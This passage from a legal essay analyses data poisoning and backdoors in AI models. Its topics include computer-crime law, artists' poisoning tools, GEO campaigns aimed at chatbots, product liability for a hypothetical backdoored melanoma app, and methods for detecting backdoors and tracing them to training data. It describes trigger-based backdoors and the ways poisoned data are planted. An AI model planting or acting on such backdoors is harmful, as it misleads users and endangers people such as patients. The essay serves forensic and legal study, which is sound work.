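Directive 2013/40 requires all EU countries except Denmark to criminalise intentionally altering, deleting or damaging computer data "without right", at least in cases that are not minor. The maximum sentence must be at least two years, or five if the attack causes serious damage. Illegal access is a separate offence, and countries may limit it to people who get past a security measure.

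The outsider with the stolen password commits both offences. The contractor did not bypass any security measure but did alter the labels, and "without right" includes conduct that the system's owner has not authorised. Under a recital, breaking an access policy or terms of service should not be the sole basis for a prosecution. This protects someone who shops online on a work computer, but gives little protection to someone who corrupts the employer's data.

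The word "alter" leaves a gap. If the contractor had entered "harmless" when first labelling the melanomas, there would have been no correct label to alter. An attacker who adds photographs of harmless moles beside stickers also leaves the existing records unchanged. The directive covers the input of data only where it seriously hinders or interrupts a system, and a model that gets most pictures right is still working. National fraud law may cover the contractor, who took money for honest labels.

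Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 fits poisoning better. Section 3 covers an unauthorised act by someone who intends to impair the "reliability" of data, or is reckless about doing so, and the maximum sentence is ten years. A false label makes a dataset less reliable even if it replaces no existing data. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager sent his former employer about five million emails and argued that mail servers exist to receive email. The High Court held that the employer's implied consent did not extend to messages meant to disrupt its system. By the same reasoning, a supplier's consent to labelling would not extend to sabotage.

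*Lennon* is less useful against a website owner. The teenager sent the emails, but a developer's crawler fetches the pages itself, so a court would have to treat the developer's download as the owner's act.

| What the person does | CFAA (US) | Directive 2013/40 (EU) | Computer Misuse Act (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes labels with a stolen password | Access and damage offences | Illegal access and data interference | Unauthorised access and impairment |
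| Changes correct labels through their own account | Probably the damage offence | Probably data interference | Probably impairment |
| Enters false labels from the start | Arguably the damage offence | Doubtful | Probably impairment |
| Publishes false pictures on their own site | Probably nothing | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |

### Artists and site owners who poison their own work

Nightshade, a tool from the University of Chicago, changes a picture's pixels in ways that people hardly notice but that teach an image model, for example, that dogs look like cats. *Nightshade* (2023), the paper that introduced it, presents it as copyright protection and a disincentive to unauthorised scraping. Ben Zhao, who leads the project, told Scientific American that hundreds of thousands of people had downloaded the tool. He hopes the cost of cleaning pictures taken without permission will persuade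 companies to pay for licences.

Other campaigners are more aggressive. Futurism reports that Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, gives site owners links to poisoned data, including faulty code, to hide in their pages for crawlers to find. By August, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* was describing a growing movement to make AI models less useful.

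No court appears to have ruled on whether any of this is lawful. The artists' best argument is that they may do what they like with their own pictures. They don't access anyone else's computer, and the developer copies the pictures without asking, which may be unlawful. Ropes & Gray's *Web Scraping in the Age of AI* (2026) lists copyright infringement, breach of contract and CFAA violations among the possible claims against scrapers. Another American law firm, Gordon Feinblatt, suggests "adding fake content or watermarks to trap infringers". Artists also have few alternatives. *Self Defense for Artists in the Age of AI* (Yacura, 2024) points out that OpenAI's opt-out form removes pictures only from future datasets.

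*A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023) suggests that it might be illegal to remove Glaze, a related tool that disguises an artist's style, from a picture. The argument relies on American copyright law, which forbids people to bypass technical measures that control access to a work. This argument is weak, because anyone can open and view a picture treated with Glaze. The paper also describes the treatment as an explicit opt-out, but a change meant to be hard to see is a poor way to give notice.

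The case against poisoning depends on its purpose and reach. Nightshade is designed to work even if developers collect only a small portion of the altered pictures, so it can spoil a model's images of dogs for every user, even if the developer licensed most of its training pictures. Someone who distributes bad data to break models also has the intent that the CFAA's damage offence requires. Stuff's *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (2026) says that American or British computer crime laws may apply to individuals, and suggests that poisoning could still be ethically justified. An ethical justification might persuade a judge to be lenient, but civil disobedience is not normally a defence.

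The artists seem to have the better argument when they alter their own pictures and post them for people to look at. Poison Fountain is harder to defend as self-protection because its data are not the site owner's work and have no use except to damage models.

Developers might also struggle to prove much damage. Researchers at the University of Cambridge and elsewhere built LightShed, which detected pictures treated with Nightshade 99.98% of the time and removed the treatment, making the pictures usable again. This undermines the argument by Nightshade's makers that detection would help artists because developers would leave treated pictures out. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, doubts that such tools amount to effective resistance, partly because an artist has to settle on one protection while a copier can try many ways around it. However, a developer that strips out Nightshade can hardly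 claim that it did not know the artist objected.

### What if a bystander is hurt?

Self-protection is much harder to argue when the tampering harms someone other than the scraper. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), an Iowa couple rigged a shotgun in an empty farmhouse, and it shot a man who broke in to take old bottles. Iowa's supreme court upheld an award of $30,000 to the burglar because owners may not use force likely to kill or seriously injure just to protect property. A patient harmed by the tampered data deserves at least as much protection as the burglar, having taken nothing.

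The comparison works only if serious injury is foreseeable. Spoiled pictures of dragons lead a model to produce bad pictures of dragons, which are unlikely to injure anyone. But if a clinic hid false diagnoses among its public photographs of moles to punish scrapers, it could foresee that patients might suffer. Faulty code falls in between, since a programmer might use a poisoned coding assistant to write a game or the software for a heart monitor.

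Criminal penalties also rise with the danger. Under the CFAA, the damage offence carries up to 10 years in prison if it could have impaired anyone's medical diagnosis or treatment, up to 20 if the offender knowingly or recklessly caused serious injury, and up to life if someone died. In Britain the maximum is life if an unauthorised act causes serious injury, or a significant risk of it, and the offender intended this or was reckless about it. The melanoma contractor changed "melanoma" to "harmless" 500 times, so a claim not to have known what the labels were for would be hard to believe.

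### Companies that pay to influence chatbots

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means preparing online material so that chatbots are more likely to mention a brand. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a writer who spent 20 minutes writing a web article that ranked him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Leading chatbots repeated the claim within 24 hours. They probably found the article through live search, since developers do not retrain large models that quickly. Such pages are poisoned training data only if a developer later trains on them, but advertising law can apply either way.

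The clearest enforcement so far has been in China. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the country's annual consumer rights broadcast in March 2026 exposed companies that fabricated promotional material to influence AI answers. In one case, an AI service recommended a smart bracelet that did not exist, according to Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026).

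In June a Beijing district regulator fined Baifu Technology, a GEO company, 50,000 yuan (about $7,000). National Business Daily's *6块荣誉牌匾是假的，“市场占有率49%”也是假的，百付科技被罚5万元并道歉* (2026) reports that the company wrote promotional articles with AI tools, paid intermediaries to post them across the web, and promised clients in its contracts a place among the top three or five results in AI search. It did not check whether the articles were true. It had also invented a 49% market share for itself and spent 2,400 yuan on six meaningless award plaques. In October, Shenzhen's regulator fined another company the same amount for testing what chatbots tend to cite and then posting made-up industry ratings, according to IT Home's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026).

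The Shenzhen fine was for false advertising, and the Beijing fine was also based largely on false claims. Chen and Zhu (2026) explain in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* that false advertising is an easier case to bring than disruption of an AI service, because the regulator need not show that a chatbot repeated the false claim or that any customer believed it. To punish a company for disruption, the regulator would have to prove technical interference, and a wrong answer from the chatbot would not be enough. Chen and Zhu would hold the client mainly responsible if it ordered the false claims, and the GEO company liable as well if it invented them or knowingly helped.

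Campaigns that repeat true but one-sided statements are harder to regulate. *On the Economic Law Regulation of Generative Engine Optimization* (Ge, 2026) proposes judging GEO by its transparency, legitimacy and proportionality as well as its truthfulness, which could cover a campaign that contains no false statements. The existing fines are also too small to deter a successful company. Beijing Youth Daily found that the March broadcast had made the business better known without stopping it.

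Western regulators could use similar rules. EU consumer law and a 2024 US Federal Trade Commission rule ban fake consumer reviews, and neither makes an exception for reviews written to influence a chatbot.

### Governments that do the same

The Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian propaganda in dozens of languages, posted an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read them, so some researchers suspect that the articles are meant for AI models. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 and found that the chatbots repeated the network's false claims in a third of their answers. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found such claims in only 5% of answers, mostly on subjects that reliable sources hardly covered. They concluded that gaps in the available information explained the results better than successful manipulation.

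Computer crime law does little here, since the network publishes on its own sites. The EU can freeze the assets of people and organisations behind Russian information manipulation, under sanctions rules it adopted in October 2024. Freezing assets may inconvenience them, but it does not compensate anyone a chatbot has misled.

A foreign government that breaks into a computer is hard to sue in US courts. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), an American living in Maryland alleged that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware. A federal appeals court dismissed the case because foreign states are generally immune from suit, and the exception for injuries did not cover spying carried out partly from abroad.

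### Why the attacker seldom pays the victims

In principle, the melanoma patient can sue the attacker for the full €400,000, but must first identify them. If someone stole the contractor's password, the supplier's records point to the contractor, whose only fault may have been choosing a weak password. Siva Kumar and colleagues noted in 2018 that engineers do not design machine learning systems with forensic investigation in mind, which makes attackers harder to identify. If the attacker lives abroad, a German judgment is of little use unless the courts there will enforce it.

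Even an attacker arrested in Germany may not have enough money to compensate the victims. Suppose the contractor is guilty and has savings of €20,000, and the app injured 25 patients who each lost €400,000. Split equally, the savings would give each patient €800, or 0.2% of the loss. Liability insurance generally does not cover deliberate harm. Bankruptcy would not cancel the contractor's debt, since German and American law both make exceptions for deliberate wrongs, but the patients might wait decades for small instalments.

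Public funds are unlikely to make up the difference. EU countries must have compensation schemes for victims of violent intentional crimes, but falsifying a label is unlikely to count as one. In the United States, the CFAA lets victims sue for "damage" or "loss", but it defines these as harm to data and systems and the cost of dealing with that harm. The developer could claim the cost of repairing its model, which often means retraining it, as Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning* points out. The patient's injury does not fit either definition well.

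The law therefore gives victims claims against businesses they can identify, which usually have money or insurance, even when a criminal is more to blame. Catching the attacker can still help the patient's claim, because a confession could establish which labels were false and when they changed.

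## How could anyone prove that tampered data caused the harm?

Few attackers confess, so a court will usually have to rely on records and on tests of the model. A full explanation of the melanoma case would establish four facts:

- Someone altered the labels.
- Training on the altered labels taught the model to treat a blue sticker as a sign of health.
- This flaw, and not an ordinary error, made the app call the patient's mole harmless.
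- The wrong answer allowed the cancer to spread.

### What the patient can leave out

Under Article 10(1) of the European Union's Product Liability Directive, a claimant must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage. Whether a product is defective depends on how safe it is, not on how it became unsafe, so the patient may need to prove only the last two of the four facts.

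An expert could do much of this without seeing any training data. Suppose the expert takes photographs of 20 confirmed melanomas and adds a blue sticker to a copy of each. If the app recognises 19 of the originals and none of the copies, it is defective, whether the cause was a criminal, a careless labeller or a programming error. The expert then edits the sticker out of the patient's own photograph. If the answer changes from "harmless" to "melanoma", the sticker caused the wrong answer. (The app maker might say that the editing itself changed the answer, so the expert should also retouch a patch of bare skin as a comparison.)

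Whether the app's answer caused the injury is a medical question. The app maker could argue that the cancer had already spread on the day of the photograph, and an oncologist would have to estimate how much difference earlier treatment would have made. If earlier treatment would have given the patient only a 40% chance of avoiding the spread, a French court could award compensation for the lost chance, but a German court generally would not.

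Other claimants still have to prove facts about the data. An American patient who sues in negligence has to show what a careful developer would have caught. An app maker that wants its money back from a supplier has to show that the supplier's labels were false. A job candidate who lost a post because of a poisoned CV-screening program also needs evidence about the data if they blame poor control of it. The proposed AI Liability Directive might have helped the candidate, but the Commission formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025, according to *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026).

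### Getting hold of the evidence

The photograph test requires the version of the app that the clinic used, which the app maker may have since replaced. Under Article 9 of the Directive, a patient who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The photograph, the app's answer and the later diagnosis might be enough, especially if a second patient reports a similar experience.

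*Product Risks Today* (2024), from the law firm Freshfields, warns companies that a court order could extend to source code, algorithms, and training and validation data. The court can also make the defendant compile new documents from the evidence it has and present complicated material in an understandable form. For example, it could order a table of every changed diagnosis, sorted by account, instead of a copy of the whole database.

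Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and under recital 42 it should not involve unspecific searches. A request for the changes to melanoma labels may therefore succeed where one for "all training records" fails. The app maker cannot refuse just because the material is a trade secret, but the court can restrict who sees the documents, close part of the hearing or release an edited transcript. The app maker can also request evidence, such as the patient's medical records.

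Article 9's most serious limit is that it covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. The history of the labels is on the data supplier's computers, and the patient may not be suing the supplier. The Directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. Freshfields adds that most continental European countries lack sophisticated disclosure rules, so it is unclear how well their courts will balance openness against secrecy.

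### When the court presumes what the patient cannot prove

Article 10 of the Directive also contains five presumptions, all of which the defendant may rebut.

| What the patient shows | What the court presumes | In the melanoma case |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | The defect | Applies if the app maker has the old version and withholds it |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The defect | Depends on which rules already apply |
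| An obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use | The defect | Probably not. The recital's example is an exploding glass bottle, and one missed melanoma is much less obvious |
| The product is defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The causal link | Probably applies, because a missed melanoma typically leads to late treatment |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | Depends on how much other evidence there is |

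The last presumption could matter most for AI. Recital 48 mentions machine learning and innovative medical devices as signs of complexity. The patient does not have to explain how the app works but must still show that a defect is likely, and a single wrong answer from the app may not be enough to show that.

Suppose again that one in 200 medical datasets contains a backdoor. A clean app misses 5% of melanomas, while the poisoned app misses every melanoma beside a sticker. One such miss is therefore 20 times more probable if the app is poisoned, which raises the probability of a backdoor from 0.5% to about 9%. A second patient with the same experience raises it to 67%, and a third to 98%. (This assumes that the lawyers did not select these patients from a larger group that included people whose melanomas the app had recognised despite a sticker.)

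### Does a breach of the AI Act prove a defect?

Articles 10 and 15 of the AI Act, which cover data quality and attacks, are mandatory rules that protect health and safety, so if the app maker breached either one, the patient could ask the court to presume that the app was defective. For instance, the technical documentation might reveal that the app maker had taken no measures against poisoning. The patient would not have to show that such measures would have stopped this attacker. The app maker could rebut the presumption by proving that its app handles stickers correctly.

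It is less clear whether breaches of the AI Act's other duties count. Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026) separates rules about the product, including Articles 10 and 15, from rules about the maker's procedures, such as risk management and technical documentation. It argues that breaching the procedural rules probably does not make a product defective, since a product can be safe even if its paperwork is poor. However, Freshfields later gives a missing risk management system as an example of a breach that could trigger the presumption.

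Recital 46 of the Directive extends the presumption to products that lack a legally required means of logging their own operation. This logging covers how the app classified each photograph, but not who changed the labels before training, so a missing label history would probably not trigger the presumption by itself. The patient would have to argue that the app maker breached Article 10 of the AI Act by failing to deal with the gap.

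None of this helps the patient in 2027, because under the European Union's amending regulation, Articles 10 and 15 will not apply to the melanoma app until August 2028, almost 20 months after the Directive starts to apply. Apps sold in the meantime will remain exempt after that date until their design changes significantly. If a private clinic buys the app in 2027 and still uses the same design in 2035, a patient injured by the app could sue under the Directive but could not rely on a breach of these articles.

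Until then, the patient can point out that the Medical Devices Regulation already requires secure development, but an expert would have to persuade the court that the state of the art in 2027 included checking training data labels.

### Does this reverse the burden of proof?

Freshfields describes the presumption for complex cases as "a de facto reversal of the burden of proof". The concern is that almost any AI product is complex, so courts would apply the presumption routinely. The manufacturer would then have to prove that a model with millions of parameters had no hidden flaw.

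According to Recital 48, the presumption preserves a fair division of risk "while avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof". Manufacturers know more about their products than injured people do, and the patient must still show that a defect or causal link is likely. The manufacturer can contest every part of the claim, including whether proof is as difficult as the patient says. The law firm CMS notes that many respondents to the public consultation on the Directive had called the old burden of proof an obstacle.

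The recital's position is stronger, at least for the melanoma app. If the law had reversed the burden of proof, the patient could win by showing only one wrong answer and an injury. On the figures above, that evidence leaves the probability of a backdoor at 9%. The app maker also only has to show that the app works normally on photographs like the patient's, rather than search the entire model for hidden flaws. That is easy to test if the maker has kept the old version.

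The objection is stronger when nobody has identified a trigger, because neither side can test for it directly. Its strength also depends on how courts interpret "likely", which the Directive does not define. German judges must ordinarily reach a firm conviction, so the presumption could change a lot in Germany. Irish courts already require only that a claim be more likely than not, so the presumption would change less in Ireland unless "likely" means something weaker.

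### Finding a backdoor in a model

Experts can also look for a backdoor without knowing the trigger or seeing the training data. Most of the recent methods are for language models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on backdoored models tending to memorise poisoned examples. When prompted with the special markers that structure a chat, these models often print fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger.

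The scanner extracts suspicious phrases from this text and tests them. A real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output much less random. The scanner does not need the exact phrase, because part of a trigger often activates the backdoor too. The method takes fairly little computation because it runs the model without training it further, but it requires the model's files. A patient would therefore need the company's cooperation or a court order unless the model was open-weight.

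Microsoft tested a scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, however, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models that had learned to write insecure code.

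Backdoors without a fixed trigger phrase are harder to find. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor that responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. To test the scanner's main assumption, they had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor.

Another approach is to look for traces that fine-tuning leaves in a model's parameters. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a test that detected every backdoor it was tried on in three families of small language models. But the test also flagged two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training). A manufacturer could use this result to challenge the test in court, because an expert may not know how somebody else trained a model. The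 paper recommends a corrected version of the test's score.

Some tests for backdoors need only a model's answers. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) compares two of them on six language models. One sends the same prompt repeatedly, and the other feeds each answer back to the model as its next prompt. On clean models, the first raised no false alarms in 1,200 attempts and the second raised two in 1,185. An alarm would therefore be fairly strong evidence of a backdoor, but a court could not tell from the low false alarm rates how many backdoors the tests miss.

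Even if a model has a backdoor, the patient must still connect it to one particular answer. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise from the model's internal activity when a backdoor is active. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which probes had a more than 99% chance of ranking a random triggered input above a random ordinary one. According to the review, however, probes cannot support causal claims.

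In court, an expert who can stop a model's bad answer by suppressing an internal signal has much better evidence than one who has only found a signal that accompanies the answer. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a paper from the French institute Inria, shows this difference in models with one billion and eight billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal signals identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the switch. Suppressing certain other signals stopped the switch.

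These methods would do little to help the melanoma patient, whose app classifies pictures. Microsoft had not tested its scanner on models that handle images as well as text. The test with stickers is simpler and more convincing, but someone has to think of trying stickers first.

### Tracing an answer back to its training data

Training data attribution estimates how a model's output would change if a particular training example had been absent or had counted for more, as *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) explains. The obvious method is to retrain the model without the example and compare the results. Doing this for every example takes far too much computation, so most methods estimate each example's effect from the trained model. Researchers check the estimates by retraining some models on random parts of the data, or by testing whether a method finds examples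 they already know to be responsible.

Redundant examples make attribution less accurate. The melanoma dataset has 500 pictures from which the model learns the same thing about stickers. Removing one would change almost nothing, so measuring each picture's effect separately might make it look as if none of them mattered.

Attribution works best on small fine-tuning sets. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), researchers fine-tuned three language models on 5,000 examples, 250 of them poisoned. Given a prompt that produced the planted behaviour, their method identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. Older methods performed poorly because the poisoned and clean examples were so similar. The poisoned share was 5%, ten times the share in the melanoma case.

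Tracing harm to specific training documents is much harder with web-scale data. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes a test on an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta with one million web texts, or about 51 million tokens. Meta trained that model on more than 15 trillion tokens, roughly 300,000 times as many. The paper's method gave better results than simpler ones, but a search of such a small sample would probably miss 250 poisoned documents.

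Attribution scores can also be unreliable. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which estimates of influence only weakly matched the real effects of changing the data. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) says that finding the data that most influenced an output "remains a fundamental open problem". A judge should therefore treat an attribution score as a lead to investigate, not as proof.

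Investigators can also examine the training files directly. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) describes methods that start from a report that an AI assistant wrote malicious code. In one, a language model reads the report alongside each candidate training file and judges whether that file caused the malicious code. In another, the model examines groups of files and narrows the search to individual files.

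Retraining the melanoma model is practical and gives better evidence than any estimate. The developer could restore the 500 labels, train the model again and repeat the photograph test. Because training involves some randomness, the developer should do this several times with each set of labels, false and corrected. If the model misses melanomas beside stickers only when trained on the false labels, those labels caused the defect. The experiment would probably take hours or days, but it requires the original pictures, both versions of the labels, the software and its settings.

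### Which records help

| Record | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the dataset at delivery | Whether the file changed after the supplier delivered it | Tampering before delivery |
| Digital signature on each version | Whose key approved the version | Whether someone had stolen the key |
| Access and editing log | Which account changed which label, and when | Who was using the account |
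| List of the models and datasets behind each product | Which other products learned from the same labels | Whether the labels were correct |
| Saved copy of each app version | How the app treated a photograph at the time | Why it did so |

The records are more convincing if their owner could not have rewritten them later. A supplier could hash its editing log every night and have an approved provider time-stamp the hash. Under the EU's eIDAS Regulation on electronic identification and trust services, courts presume that a qualified time stamp shows the right date and that the data have not changed since. A judge could then accept that a log from March 2026 is unaltered without trusting the supplier, though the log may still contain false entries made before the time stamp.

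A developer could also keep evidence of the training process. *PoTS* (2025) proposes "proof of training steps", which would let an auditor check whether the developer trained the model as it claimed. This could expose someone who secretly added poisoned examples during training, but it could not detect labels that were already false in the approved dataset.

Companies may need to keep the evidence for a long time. Product Law Perspective, a legal blog, advises them to consider the Directive's ten-year and 25-year limits when deciding how long to keep documents. The AI Act and the device rules require manufacturers to keep technical documentation for ten years, but neither clearly requires them to keep a record of every change to every label.

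### The melanoma case with complete records

Suppose all the companies kept everything. The app maker discloses the version the clinic used, and the photograph test shows that it misses every melanoma beside a sticker. The supplier's log shows that one account changed 500 diagnoses over two nights. Retraining confirms that those changes caused the defect, and the patient wins €400,000.

The photograph test would probably have been enough for that. The other records save the patient time and expert fees, and make the app maker more likely to settle.

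These records matter more when the app maker seeks its money back. The saved copy of the developer's model shows that the model was already defective on arrival. The developer has the hash from the day of delivery, which proves that the supplier sent the false labels. The log also shows that nobody had approved the changes, although the contract required a second person's approval. Under the liability caps from the earlier example, the app maker recovers €100,000 and bears €300,000, while the developer recovers €50,000 from the supplier. If the log revealed gross negligence, the developer might also be able to challenge the supplier's cap.

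### The same case with no records

Suppose nobody kept a log, a hash or an old version of anything, and the app maker has since trained a new model on other data. The patient still has the photograph, the app's answer in the clinic's file and the later diagnosis.

The app maker has nothing to disclose, so it has not refused disclosure. Article 9 does not require companies to create evidence they never had. A German court can draw conclusions against a party that wrongfully destroyed evidence, but this is little help if the supplier never recorded the changes.

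The patient's best chance is to rely on the presumption for complex cases. A claim based on only one missed melanoma would probably fail. If the app also missed melanomas in two other patients, the court may well presume the defect, and the app maker can't test the old app to rebut the presumption. The outcome therefore depends on whether the patients find each other. If someone finds a copy of the old app at a clinic that never installed the update, one patient could win without the others.

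If the app maker loses, it pays €400,000 and probably recovers nothing. It can't show that the developer's model was already defective when delivered, because the developer can say that the app maker introduced the fault when building the app. The developer can't prove that the supplier's labels were false either.

### Do the rules reward companies for keeping records?

An app maker with a sound product should keep records, because they are its best defence against a mistaken claim. If the product is defective, however, keeping records can leave the app maker worse off. With complete records, it loses the patient's case and bears €300,000 after recovering €100,000 from the developer. Without records, it bears €400,000 if it loses and nothing if it wins. Leaving aside fines and legal costs, keeping no records is therefore cheaper whenever the patient's chance of winning without them is below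 75%. If the developer's cap were €300,000, that threshold would fall to 25%. Higher caps on liability between companies therefore give an app maker more reason to preserve evidence, even though they do not affect the patient's rights.

The app maker has reason to keep records because it does not know in advance whether its product is defective, and deliberately deleting evidence is risky when the law requires it to keep some. Only the data supplier can record who changed the labels, but it has less reason to do so. It is probably not liable to the patient, and its customer usually has to prove a breach of contract. A detailed editing log could supply that proof, so a supplier worried only about lawsuits may prefer not to have one.

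A buyer can improve the supplier's incentives with a contract that requires the supplier to keep the log for ten years and, if the log is missing, to prove that the labels were correct on delivery. The legislature could do something similar for patients by extending the Directive's presumption about missing operating logs to missing label histories. Small suppliers would object to the cost, but a record of 500 changed labels takes up less storage space than a photograph.
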